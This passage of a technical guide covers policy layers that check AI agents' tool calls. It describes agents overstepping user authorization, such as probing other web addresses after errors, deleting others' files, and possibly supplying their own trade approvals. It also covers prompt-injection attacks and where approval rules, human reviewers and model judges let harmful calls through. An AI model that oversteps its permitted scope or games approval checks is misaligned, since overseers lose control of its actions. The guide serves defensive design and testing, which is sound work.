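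Because the threshold rises each time, RATION can interrupt a persistent agent but can't stop it. If the threshold starts at ten calls and the agent repeats every call that RATION holds, the agent can make 100 calls after only six interruptions. There is a firm cap on the total only if the user's request sets one, and most people don't think to say how many times an agent may restart a service.

### Which controls stopped the attacks

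Du and colleagues added RATION's controls one at a time on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent has to adapt its plan to what it finds:

| Controls | Attack success rate | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| User's limits on single calls | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| + user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| + list of tools | 5.9% | 63.6% |
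| + thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The limits on single calls account for about 60% of the drop in attack success (31.3 of 52.3 percentage points). These are stateless rules, such as "send only to Alice," and need no estimate of risk. The thresholds from past runs, which come closest to a risk score, account for 4.5 points. They stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the other defenses, but agents also completed fewer of the users' tasks.

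The order in which the controls were added affects these figures, because a control added last can only stop attacks that the others missed. The thresholds might have stopped many more attacks if Du and colleagues had tested them alone. But when they ran the same experiment in the telecom part of DTap, adding the thresholds left the attack success rate unchanged at 6.4%.

The AgentDyn tests used GPT-4.1, an older model. Du and colleagues chose it because none of these attacks worked on GPT-5.4 even without a defense, which would have left no successful attacks for a defense to prevent.

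RATION relies mostly on the limits that a model extracts from the user's request. If the model returns them in an invalid form, it gets one more try. If that fails too, the agent runs without any limits from the request. For payments or outgoing messages, it would be safer to ask the user to restate the request.

### Harmless errors on the web

Du and colleagues also tested RATION on two kinds of web error from *Agent Meltdowns*, the study in which ordinary errors led agents to overreach. In 12 tasks, the page the user had named didn't exist. In another 18, the website refused requests because it had received too many. Without a defense, agents did something unsafe in 83.3% of the runs with missing pages, mostly by probing other addresses on the site, and in 11.1% of the runs with refused requests. With RATION, agents did nothing unsafe in either set of runs and completed every task when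 there was no error.

For the missing pages, the number of unsafe runs fell from 10 out of 12 to none under RATION, which is unlikely to be chance. But with only 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate under RATION extends to about 26%. For the refused requests, the number of unsafe runs fell only from two to none.

Du and colleagues credit the cumulative thresholds, because an agent that keeps searching makes more calls than usual. But they didn't test each control separately in this test. The users in the missing-page tasks named a specific address, so a limit on the address alone might have prevented the probing. The test also didn't measure whether the agents did something useful after an error, such as telling the user that the page was missing.

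### Units and calibration

Anyone who sets a threshold should be able to say what one unit means. In the system from Cheng and colleagues, a unit can be a dollar of expected loss, and in RATION it is a tool call or a token. In the vendor demonstration, a document adds 30 points, but there is no basis for deciding whether 30 is too many.

Arbitrary point values can produce misleading scores. If a routine call adds two points and the threshold is 50, an agent reaches the threshold after 25 routine calls, even if it has read nothing sensitive. A total that only goes up will cross any threshold if the session is long enough, so it may measure the session's length more than its danger.

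Counts have clear units, but they measure how unusual a run is, and an unusual run can be harmless. Like a budget, a count also misses a theft that requires sending only one email.

To calibrate the threshold, a team can use logging mode, as it would for a budget, to count how many normal sessions each possible threshold would interrupt. It should do the same with simulated attacks, because a threshold that rarely interrupts normal work is useless if attacks don't reach it.

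The past runs used for calibration have to resemble the work the agent will do. When Du and colleagues calibrated RATION on runs of model-written requests instead of the benchmark's own, attack success hardly changed. But on the ASB benchmark, agents completed only 48.3% of harmless tasks, down from 80.0%.

There also have to be enough past runs. With fewer than 20 runs in a category, RATION's 95th percentile is simply the highest value in those runs. If new runs resemble the $n$ past ones, the chance that the next run exceeds the highest value so far is at most

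$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

That is 5% with 19 past runs but 20% with only four. AgentDyn has roughly 20 tasks in each subject area, and RATION divides them among several categories, so many of its thresholds on AgentDyn were probably each based on a handful of runs.

### False alarms

A threshold at the 95th percentile interrupts about 5% of normal runs. RATION has three such thresholds, and a run can cross any of them. If $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ are the events of crossing each one, then

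$$5\% \le P(A_1 \cup A_2 \cup A_3) \le 15\%.$$

The rate is 5% if the same runs cross all three thresholds and 15% if no run crosses more than one. It is probably well below 15%, because a run with many tool calls usually uses many tokens too.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. Suppose one session in 1,000 is an attack and the thresholds catch 90% of attacks. Among 1,000 sessions, there will be about 50 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so only about one alarm in 56 is real. At a false-alarm rate of 15%, only about one alarm in 168 is real.

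The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after each one. In Du and colleagues' tests, a false alarm does little harm because the agent only has to reread the request and propose the call again. If every alarm goes to a person, the same threshold could make the system unusable. Du and colleagues suggest the 99th percentile for teams that want fewer interruptions, which would lower the false-alarm rate for three thresholds to between 1% and 3%. But a category needs at least 100 past runs before its 99th percentile can differ from the highest value.

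A risk score alone is little help to a person reviewing an alarm. In a sample log entry from Sigdel and Baral, a call to overwrite a configuration file has a risk score of 0.71. The entry also includes a reason, that overwriting this type of file requires approval, and a suggested change to the call. A person can check that reason without knowing how the software calculated 0.71.

Du and colleagues recommend showing users which rule triggered the alarm and the quantity it measured. For example, the message could say "This task has changed 14 records, and similar tasks rarely change more than eight," which the user can compare with what they asked for. When a session total triggers the alarm, the message should list the events that added points and the details of the waiting call. In the vendor review, the most useful detail would have been the recipient's address, which had no effect on the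 score.

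## Pausing a call for a person or a second model to decide

A high risk score can pause a call, and so can an ordinary rule, such as one that holds any refund above $500. A person or a second model then decides whether the call runs. In tests, people approved most of what they saw, including dangerous commands. Second models did better with obvious dangers but often let a call through when nobody had told them exactly what the user permitted.

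### What happens during a pause

AEGIS, the gateway that Yuan and colleagues built, handles a risky call as follows:

1. The gateway answers "pending," and the agent stops completely. No tool runs, and the harness makes no further model calls.
2. A reviewer opens a dashboard that shows the tool's name, the full arguments and the patterns that made the call look risky.
3. The reviewer chooses Allow or Block. The agent's software checks for an answer every two seconds and stops waiting after five minutes.
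4. The gateway records the decision in a signed log. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so an auditor can detect later changes.

Stopping the whole agent while a call awaits a decision is safe, but an unanswered question about an email then also holds up harmless file reads. A policy layer could instead let the agent do other work while the call waits. After approval, it should recheck the call against its other rules before running it, because the budget may be spent or a price may be out of date.

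If nobody answers an approval request, the call should not run. Otherwise an attacker could act at night, when nobody is there to refuse. Databricks denies a call when a policy check fails or times out. It also blocks calls that would otherwise pause for approval if the service has no way to ask the user. The agent should get a message that the call expired, or it may tell the user that an email was sent when it wasn't.

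The reviewer also needs to know what the call will do. For an email, seeing the real recipient and body is usually enough, but seeing the agent's summary of them isn't. Agents that write code to call their tools need a check after the code is written. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for CUGA, an IBM agent. Once CUGA has written its code, software scans it and pauses if it finds a call to a sensitive tool.

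The text of a shell command may show very little about what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean && make` in *Shall We Approve?*. In one project it deletes old build files, while in another the project's build instructions make it delete the source code and its history. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's container and runs the command there without network access. A model then gets a short report of the effects, such as changed files and attempted connections. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot.

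Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. When the approving model had only the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. Adding the report of effects lowered these figures to 1.0% and 7.8%. The test didn't include human approvers, but a person who sees only `make clean` also lacks information about its effects. Caper can't undo effects outside the container, such as a payment, and a malicious tool could delay its damage until a later run.

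### What an approval must be tied to

An approval should cover one call. The policy layer therefore has to store which call the person approved, who approved it, when the approval expires and whether the agent has used it. Let $h(c)$ be a fingerprint of the call $c$, calculated from the tool, all the arguments and the account. An approval $a$ stores a fingerprint $h_a$, an approver $u_a$ and an expiry time $x_a$. If $U(c)$ is the set of people who may approve the call, it can run at time $t$ only if

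$$h(c)=h_a \;\wedge\; u_a\in U(c) \;\wedge\; t\le x_a \;\wedge\; a\text{ is unused}.$$

For a command that runs code, the fingerprint also has to cover the files involved. Otherwise the agent could get approval for `make clean` and then edit the build instructions. Caper avoids this problem because it keeps the result of the run that the model approved.

### AWS's approval rule for large trades

The fictional private bank in AWS's example requires an advisor's approval for any trade over $25,000, and each approval should cover one trade. AWS's rule allows a trade if it costs less than $25,000, or if a call to `approve_trade` with the status "approved" completed in the last 24 hours and no trade has completed since.

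Suppose the advisor has just approved a purchase of $30,000 of ACME shares. Taken alone, the rule gives these results:

| What the agent requests next | AWS's rule | What the approval should allow |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 of ACME | Allow | Allow |
| $50,000 of ZENITH | Allow | Deny |
| $500 of ACME and, once that completes, $30,000 of ACME | Allow the first, deny the second | Allow both |
| $30,000 of ACME twice, the second time before the first trade completes | Allow both | Allow one |

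The ZENITH trade goes through because the rule doesn't compare it with the trade the advisor approved. The $500 trade needs no approval but uses up the advisor's approval anyway, because the rule looks for any completed trade. Two pending trades can share an approval because the gateway can check the second before the first completes. A trade that goes through but times out also leaves the approval unused.

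A more basic problem is that the rule takes the word "approved" from the input to `approve_trade`, not from its output. If the agent can call that tool, it might supply the approval itself. The rule is also a permit, so any other permit for trades can allow a large trade without approval.

AWS's rule for selling shares is better because it checks the approval tool's output and requires an approval from the last hour for the same stock and number of shares. But nothing marks the approval as used, so the agent could repeat the sale until the approval is an hour old.

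A stronger design gives each approval its own identifier. The approval tool shows the advisor the proposed trade, and returns the identifier along with the trade's details. The agent must include the identifier when it requests the trade. In Dogwood, with names shortened, the main rule could be:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"execute_trade", resource)
when { context.input.cost >= 25000 }
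unless temporal {
    formerly within 10m Action::"approve_trade"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        output.approved: true,
        output.approval_id: context.input.approval_id,
        output.portfolio_id: context.input.portfolio_id,
        output.symbol: context.input.symbol,
        output.side: context.input.side,
        output.cost: context.input.cost
    }
};
```

A second forbid rule should block a large trade if the session's history contains more than one trade request with the same identifier. Because this rule counts requests, it blocks the second trade even while the first is pending. Small trades carry no identifier and don't use up the approval. If a trade fails, the advisor has to check what happened and approve the trade again.

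The person or model deciding on a paused call must answer somewhere the agent can't reach. For outside agents, Databricks uses an MCP feature that sends the user to a web page to answer. If a trade needs two approvers, the rule must also check that they are different people. AWS warns that its `count` operator counts events, so one person could approve twice.

An even safer design would have the policy layer store the proposed trade, mark the approval as used and then run the stored copy, so the model would not have to write the trade again. AgentCore's rules can't do this, so the bank would need other software.

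### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every call if nearly every call were safe.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. In each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides, blocked 89% of the same commands.

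Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people protecting their company's database might be more careful. This lack of stakes explains the low overall figure better than it explains the decline over a session, but the decline may also appear because the people who click fastest are the ones who reach 50 prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, so many real users avoid the prompts altogether.

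In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. Some of the seven were arguably welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third of these participants let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and about a third let it read private messages.

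Another group first wrote standing rules for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things, with a choice of "allow," "ask" or "never." They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. Prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 per person, but participants approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The total time, including writing the rules, wasn't reliably lower. The groups were small and Yan didn't assign all the participants at random, but the result is a reason not to assume that fewer prompts will make people more careful.

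In a third group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions, and participants approved 46% of the overreaching ones. If the system had denied all ten, it would have stopped every overreaching action, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required.

A team can safely reduce permission prompts by writing fixed rules for routine calls and letting code run freely inside a sandbox. It can also ask people about larger decisions, such as whether to accept a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently don't approve plans automatically.

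Letting a model decide removes far more approval prompts. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started in auto mode on every plan.

### How many calls a person can review

If agents make $n$ calls a day, a share $p$ of them pauses and each review takes $m$ minutes, the reviewers need

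$$\frac{npm}{60}\ \text{hours a day}.$$

If 2% of 10,000 calls are paused and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take ten hours, more than one person's working day. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision when they had to approve everything. At that speed, the same 200 reviews would take less than half an hour, but the reviewer would have little time to notice a wrong account number.

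Pausing 1% of calls brings the work down to five hours, which one person could do in an eight-hour shift. But calls don't arrive at convenient intervals. Suppose they arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda=12.5$ an hour, and the reviewer can handle $\mu=20$ an hour. If review times follow an exponential distribution, the average wait before a review starts is

$$W=\frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu-\lambda)}=\frac{12.5}{20\times 7.5}\ \text{hours}=5\text{ minutes}.$$

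That equals AEGIS's time limit, so many calls would expire before the reviewer decided. Pausing only 0.5% of calls would reduce the average wait to about 80 seconds. The team could also add a reviewer or allow more time for calls that aren't urgent.

### A second model as the judge

Google's semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026, use a second model to judge an agent's tool calls. A company writes rules in plain English, such as "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less." Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* explains that a gateway intercepts each tool call the agent's model proposes and sends it to the second model, along with the rules, the user's prompt, the chat history and the list of tools. The second model checks whether the call fits what the user asked for and whether it breaks a rule. If the call fails either check, the gateway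 replaces it with a denial message.

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance agent that may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. When hidden text in a document later instructs the agent to delete draft forecasts, the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

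A judge can apply rules about meaning. For example, a fixed rule can check the recipient's address but can't recognize quarterly results that the agent has paraphrased. However, the judge's rule is still text that a model reads and may misapply. This is better than putting the rule in the agent's prompt, because the agent doesn't control the judge and an attacker has to get a harmful call past both models. Google warns that verdicts may vary and recommends testing the rules without enforcement first. Google's judge also doesn't check streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece, so any calls in them bypass it.

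The judge's mistakes depend partly on what it can see. When checking a tool call, Databricks' judge sees only the call and its arguments, so it can't compare the call with the user's request. It skips calls without arguments, which would include a call to a tool like `empty_trash`. Google's judge sees the chat history, which may contain an attacker's text.

Anthropic gives its judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the tools' results. This keeps out injected instructions and stops the agent from arguing for its own call. In Anthropic's tests, restoring the removed text made the judge worse at catching agents that had overstepped. But without that text, the judge can't check whether a job number came from a search or whether the agent made it up.

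### How often model judges are wrong

Tests of successive versions of Claude Code's auto mode give very different error rates:

| Calls tested | Share that auto mode let through |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped | 17% |
| 24 out-of-scope actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 54% |

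The first three results are Anthropic's own. The 17% figure comes from so few actions that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't approved overwriting the branch's history.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic approvers in Codex and Qwen Code. Codex's let through 93% of out-of-scope actions, and Qwen Code's let through 80%. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. The agent tried to delete someone else's, and the approver let it. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the broken rule appeared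 neither in the user's request nor in any tool's output, so a person with the same information would probably have made many of the same mistakes.

When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the approvers let through only 8% to 26% of those actions. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions, and Claude Code's rate of false blocks fell from 42% to 2%. These results are a best case because the added rules came from the answer key. When the agents ran the tasks again with the rules in the request, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

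Using a stronger model as the judge didn't reliably help. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with a stronger judge. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because Opus refused to answer the more detailed second check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Verdicts also changed between runs. In three runs on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's default judge missed 13, 10 and 16.

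Codex's approver sometimes allowed actions it had rated low on authorization. In one run with the added rules, it gave 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating but approved 16 of those 76, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. Ordinary code could block every call with a low rating, though that might also block some legitimate ones.

Auto mode is also weak against harm hidden in code. In tests by Wu and colleagues, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm with auto mode running. The figure was 6.9% when they replaced its judge with Caper, using the same model.

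### Which decisions suit people, judges and fixed rules

| Question | Best decided by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the refund above $80? Does this user own the file? | A fixed rule | Software can look up the answer |
| Does this email reveal unreleased results? Did the user ask for this? | A model judge | The answer depends on meaning, and there are too many calls for people to review |
| Should the bank sell a client's largest holding today? | A person | The decision is rare and costly, and may depend on facts that aren't in any record |

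By this standard, Google's refund rule doesn't need a judge, and neither do many of the rules that Yang and colleagues added, such as one that lets the agent delete only the user's own files. Once somebody has stated that rule, software can enforce it by looking up each file's owner.

Fixed rules should run first, and neither a judge model nor a human reviewer should be able to override a prohibition. The judge model can then deny calls that clearly don't fit the request and pause the few that need a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Such a review does little good if the reviewer is tired from answering dozens of earlier prompts, so those calls should go to someone who has time to check them.

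## Turning written policy into rules and testing them

A company that deploys an agent has usually already written rules for how its human staff handle refunds, transfers or trades. Somebody has to translate these into formal rules before a policy layer can enforce them. Mistakes in the translation are easy to miss because a wrong rule can run for months without producing an error message. The rules AWS published for its fictional private bank contain several such mistakes.

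### From sentences to requirements

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a customer-service agent at a retail bank. One sentence in the bank's policy allows refunds only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. UTC and only up to $2,500. That sentence contains two requirements, and a translator who treats them as a single requirement can easily leave one out. The first step is therefore to split the document into numbered requirements with one condition each.

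The translator then decides whether software could check each requirement from the proposed call and the session's history, and lists the facts the check needs. Some of the bank's requirements come out like this:

| Requirement | Facts needed | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund at most $2,500 | The call's `amount` and its unit | Rule for a single call |
| Transfer only if the caller verified their identity for that account in the last 15 minutes | The account in the call; the account and result of the verification | Rule on session history |
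| Reject disputes that contain a Social Security number | The call's `description` and a detector's confidence | Rule that calls a detector |
| Remove Social Security numbers before storing a dispute | The text to change | Separate software, since AgentCore's rules can only allow or deny |
| No wire transfers on weekends or bank holidays | The date and a holiday calendar | The payment system, since Dogwood has neither weekdays nor holidays |
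| At most ten transfers a day per customer, across all sessions | A total from every session | The payment system |
| Act in the customer's best financial interest | None that software can look up | Prompts, training and evaluation |

The last four rows belong on a list of requirements that the policy layer doesn't enforce, with a person responsible for each. Without that list, readers of the policy may assume that the software enforces all of it. Entries can come off the list if the policy layer becomes able to enforce them. For example, Dogwood's time windows only look back from the current call, but InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add windows tied to the clock, which would allow limits that reset at midnight.

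Written policies also leave choices open. "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three per caller or three per account, and "recently" can't be turned into a rule until someone defines it. The policy's owner should make these choices and amend the document so that it still matches the rules. Rules must also use the same units as the tool. If the refund tool counts in cents, the rule `amount <= 2500` caps refunds at $25, not $2,500.

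### Translation by a language model

AWS offers a tool that uses a language model for most of this work. The model splits the document into requirements, sets aside those that Dogwood can't express, and translates the rest using a list of the agent's tools with their arguments and results. Dogwood's compiler then checks each rule. If it rejects one, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

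The compiler can check that a rule parses and that every tool and field in it exists, but not that the rule means the same as the original sentence. The model also fills in details that the written policy leaves out. For example, the requirement about Social Security numbers gives no confidence level, so the translation uses the detector's default of 0.2. AWS gives no accuracy figure for the tool. The tool returns each rule next to its original sentence, and AWS tells customers to compare the two.

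Palumbo and colleagues did measure accuracy, for a pipeline that translates written policy into FORGE's Datalog rules. It makes four checks:

1. **Coverage.** Every numbered requirement must have at least one rule.
2. **Faithfulness.** Every rule must have a requirement that justifies it. A model receives the rule without the original sentence and describes in plain English what the rule does. The pipeline then compares this description with the sentence. If the model had the sentence from the start, it might read the intended meaning into an ambiguous rule.
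3. **Assumptions about the data.** The pipeline uses recorded runs to check details such as who sends the messages labeled "user." If a rule gets this wrong, it may never match anything, and no error will appear.
4. **Agreement with a judge.** A model reads the written policy and decides whether each call in the recorded runs was allowed. The pipeline revises the rules until they give the same answers, except where the judge turns out to be wrong.

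The researchers ran the pipeline five times on the airline policy from τ²-Bench and tested each translation on three tasks that the pipeline hadn't used. Agents succeeded in 67 of 75 trials (89.3%), compared with 15 of 15 under a policy written by hand. They succeeded in all 15 trials under two of the five translations, but in only 10 of 15 under the worst.

Seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which the rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The airline's policy requires a covered reason, such as illness, only when the customer's right to cancel comes from travel insurance. The faulty translations required a reason for every cancellation, or required the customer's latest message to confirm it. The judge missed these errors because the recorded runs contained only three attempts to cancel, all of which broke the policy, so a rule that denied every cancellation would have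 matched the judge's decisions. The judge and the translator also used the same model, so they could misread a sentence in the same way.

A perfect score on this benchmark wouldn't prove that a translation is complete, because the benchmark mainly checks the final state of the database. In 17 of the retail trials without FORGE, agents looked up products before authenticating the customer, which the policy forbids, but 13 of those trials still got full marks. Even the handwritten rules don't enforce the limit of one tool call at a time, which is in both written policies. In the airline tests, agents broke this limit in about a third of the turns in which they used tools.

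### Reviewing AWS's rules for the private bank

The private bank's compliance team has seven requirements, and AWS gives a Dogwood policy for each. The comparison below uses a copy of the post dated August 7, 2026, so AWS may have corrected some of the rules since.

| Requirement | What the published rule does |
|---|---|
| Look up the profile, then load the portfolio, before any trade | Restricts loading and rebalancing portfolios, but not trading |
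| Trade only in a portfolio that the profile lookup returned | Compares the `profile_id` in the two calls and ignores the portfolio |
| Use a market price no more than one minute old | Requires a price no more than 30 seconds old, for any security |
| Trade at most $60,000 per session | Adds up a `cost` field from price lookups instead of trades |
| Get approval for each trade over $25,000 | Accepts an approval for a different trade |
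| Don't buy a security and then sell it at a loss | Has an extra closing brace and refers to tools the agent doesn't have |
| Stop trading and rebalancing after 15 minutes without the advisor | Allows both only when the advisor has been absent for 15 minutes |

The way the rules combine makes these errors worse. A call is allowed if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. AWS wrote the cap and the preconditions as separate permits, and none of the seven policies contains a forbid.

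Suppose somebody fixes the syntax, defines the missing tools and installs only these policies. In a new session, the agent first requests a $1 million trade. The gateway allows it, because the advisor hasn't interacted with the agent yet and so the inverted permit in the last row applies. If the agent instead tries to look up the client's profile, the gateway denies the request, because no rule permits it.

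Dogwood's compiler would catch the extra brace and any tool or field that doesn't exist, but not the inverted rule or the 30-second limit, because both are valid Dogwood. A person checking coverage would notice that no rule enforces the first requirement for trades.

AWS's own documentation has better patterns. In AWS's example of a budget, a forbid adds up the transfers themselves, including the one under consideration, and another example compares a field of an earlier result with the current call. Applied to the bank, with names shortened, these patterns give:

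```
permit (principal, action == Action::"execute_trade", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"execute_trade", resource)
when temporal {
    exists (traded: Long).
        (sum c for (c: Long), (when_asked: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 24h (
                Action::"execute_trade"::request{
                    eventResource: resource,
                    input.cost: c
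                } && tp(when_asked)))) == traded
        && traded > 60000
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"execute_trade", resource)
unless temporal {
    formerly within 24h Action::"get_client_profile"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        output.portfolio_id: context.input.portfolio_id
    }
};
```

The plain permit allows trading, and any single forbid can block a trade. The requirements about loading the portfolio, fresh prices and the advisor's absence can take the same form as the last rule, with their own events and time windows. The lookups need plain permits too. The last rule again assumes that each client has one portfolio.

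With the bank's figures, and assuming that the advisor approves the $30,000 trade, the corrected cap works like this:

| Trade requested | Total including this trade | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $15,000 | Allow |
| $22,000 | $37,000 | Allow |
| $30,000 | $67,000 | Deny |
| $23,000 | $60,000 | Allow |
| $1 | $60,001 | Deny |

The denied trade doesn't count toward the total. AWS's budget example uses `>=`, which would wrongly deny the $23,000 trade here, since the bank allows a total of exactly $60,000. The bank also needs a forbid rule for trades that cost zero or less.

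Dogwood's windows can't exceed 24 hours, but an active session can last longer, so the rule limits trades in any 24 hours instead of in the whole session. The whole-session limit belongs on the list of things the policy layer doesn't enforce.

### Test cases

A test case for these rules consists of a trace, which is an ordered list of calls and results, and the expected decision. Every rule needs at least one trace that it should allow and one that it should deny. FORGE's translated cancellation rule was wrong because the recorded runs had only traces that it should deny.

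The denied trace should differ from the allowed one in a single fact. If it differs in two, another rule may cause the denial, and the test will pass even though the rule under test is broken. For the bank, a basic set might be:

| Test | Trace | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in order | The advisor interacts with the agent; it looks up the profile (portfolio 8821), loads the portfolio, gets the price of ACME and asks to buy $15,000 of ACME in 8821 | Allow |
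| One wrong fact | The same, but the trade is in portfolio 3347 | Deny |
| Just inside the limit | The same as the first trace, but the price is 59 seconds old | Allow |
| Just outside the limit | The same, but the price is 61 seconds old | Deny |
| Concurrent calls | The same preparation, then three $24,000 trades at once | Allow two, deny one |
| Missing fact | The first trace, but the trade has no `cost` | Deny |
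| False fact | The first trace, but the `cost` is −$15,000 | Deny |
| Failed step | The first trace, but the price lookup returns an error | Deny |

Tests near the limit are worth writing. AWS's tests for the price rule use a price that is four seconds old, one that is two minutes old, and a missing price. All three would give the expected result whether the limit was 30 seconds or one minute, so they can't reveal the mismatch, but a test with a 45-second-old price would.

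The three concurrent trades have the same amount to test whether the sum counts identical amounts only once. If it did, the total would stay at $24,000 and all three would go through.

False facts are most dangerous when they look normal. If the agent enters a cost of $15,000 for a $150,000 order, the policy layer can't detect the error. A tester has to run the trade in a copy of the trading system and confirm that the system blocks spending above the amount the policy layer checked.

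Handwritten rules need similar tests for loose conditions. FORGE's airline policy accepts a customer's confirmation from anywhere in the conversation and doesn't tie it to a reservation. A tester could have the customer confirm a change to one reservation and have the agent change a different one.

Tests can also settle contradictions in the documentation. The AWS post gives an example limit of three refunds an hour and says that a denied refund still counts toward it. But the rule counts request events, and AWS's reference documentation says that the gateway records these only for authorized calls. To check which is right, a tester can send one refund that another rule denies, then three valid ones. If the denied refund counts, the gateway will block the third valid one.

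Recorded sessions contain combinations that nobody thought to test. The tester runs each past call through the new rules, using the history as it stood at the time, and examines every decision that changed. In a speed test with recorded calls and a fixed history, FORGE's monitor made about 24,000 decisions a second, but rebuilding the history for each call would take longer.

Replaying a recorded session is informative only up to the first decision that the new rules change. If they deny a call that originally ran, the agent would have received an error and might have done something else, so the rest of the recording no longer applies. Past sessions may contain no attacks, so the team has to add some.

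### Checking every possible request

Tests cover only the traces that somebody chose. For plain Cedar rules, a solver can cover every possible request. The toolkit in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* translates policies into logical formulas and can then search for a request $r$ that a new policy allows and the old one doesn't:

$$\exists r:\ \text{allow}_{\text{new}}(r) \wedge \neg\,\text{allow}_{\text{old}}(r).$$

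If no such request exists, the change grants no new permissions. Searching in the other direction finds any permissions the change removes. AWS proved in Lean that the translation into formulas is correct.

In AWS's example, a photo-sharing app lets people view their own photos and anyone's public PNG or JPEG files. A developer splits this rule into three simpler ones, including a forbid for private files. The toolkit reports that the new policy allows less than the old one, because the forbid also stops owners from viewing their private photos. When the developer moves the privacy condition into the permit for public files, the toolkit confirms that the policy is equivalent to the original.

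The toolkit can also find permits that have no effect, conditions that can never be true, and policies that deny every request of some type. It can't determine whether a rule matches what its author intended, so two equivalent policies may both be wrong.

This analysis doesn't work on rules about history, but a team could probably still apply part of it. Since Dogwood evaluates the history first and passes the result to Cedar as a field, the team could write a plain Cedar version of its policy with true-or-false inputs such as `over_cap`. The solver could then check that the policy never allows a trade when `over_cap` is true. This check would have exposed the bank's separate permits. It wouldn't have revealed that the total came from price lookups, because the solver would take the value of `over_cap` as given.

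Datalog falls in between. Palumbo and colleagues note that, before deployment, a team can check a Datalog policy for redundant rules and for contradictions between allow and deny rules, and can work out when the policy would block a sensitive action. These checks can't always give an answer for recursive rules, such as those that pass taint labels along a chain. No algorithm can decide in general whether two recursive Datalog policies give the same results for every possible set of facts. FORGE's rules can also call outside functions, including language models, whose answers a solver can't predict.

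### From logging to enforcement

After testing a new rule, a team can run it on live traffic in logging mode. With AgentCore, the team can do this for a single rule while the others stay enforced. This is much safer than switching the whole policy engine to logging, which would suspend the existing protections.

Logs from this mode can exaggerate how often a rule would interrupt work. An agent that reached the $60,000 cap under enforcement would be denied and might stop, but in logging mode it may keep trading, so one session could log dozens of denials. It makes more sense to count the sessions with at least one logged denial and have a person review the first one in each.

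If a team reviews $n$ representative sessions and finds no wrong denials, the true share of sessions with one is, with 95% confidence, below about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

A clean run of 300 sessions therefore suggests that the rule wrongly interrupts fewer than 1% of sessions. At 5,000 sessions a day, that could still mean up to 50 wrongful interruptions, so the team should first enforce the rule for a small group, such as its own staff, and then expand. It should keep each session on either the old or the new rules, because a session that switches halfway has a history that neither version would have produced. A rule that prevents a severe loss may be worth enforcing from the first day, even if it blocks some legitimate work.

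### Versions and decision logs

Each version of the policy should include the written requirements, the rules, the tests and the list of tools they assume. The team should rerun the tests whenever any of these changes. If a developer renames a tool's field from `cost` to `total_cost`, a cap that still adds up `cost` may never apply again.

To explain a decision later, an auditor needs to be able to repeat it. The log therefore has to include:

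- the tool, all arguments, the verified caller and the session
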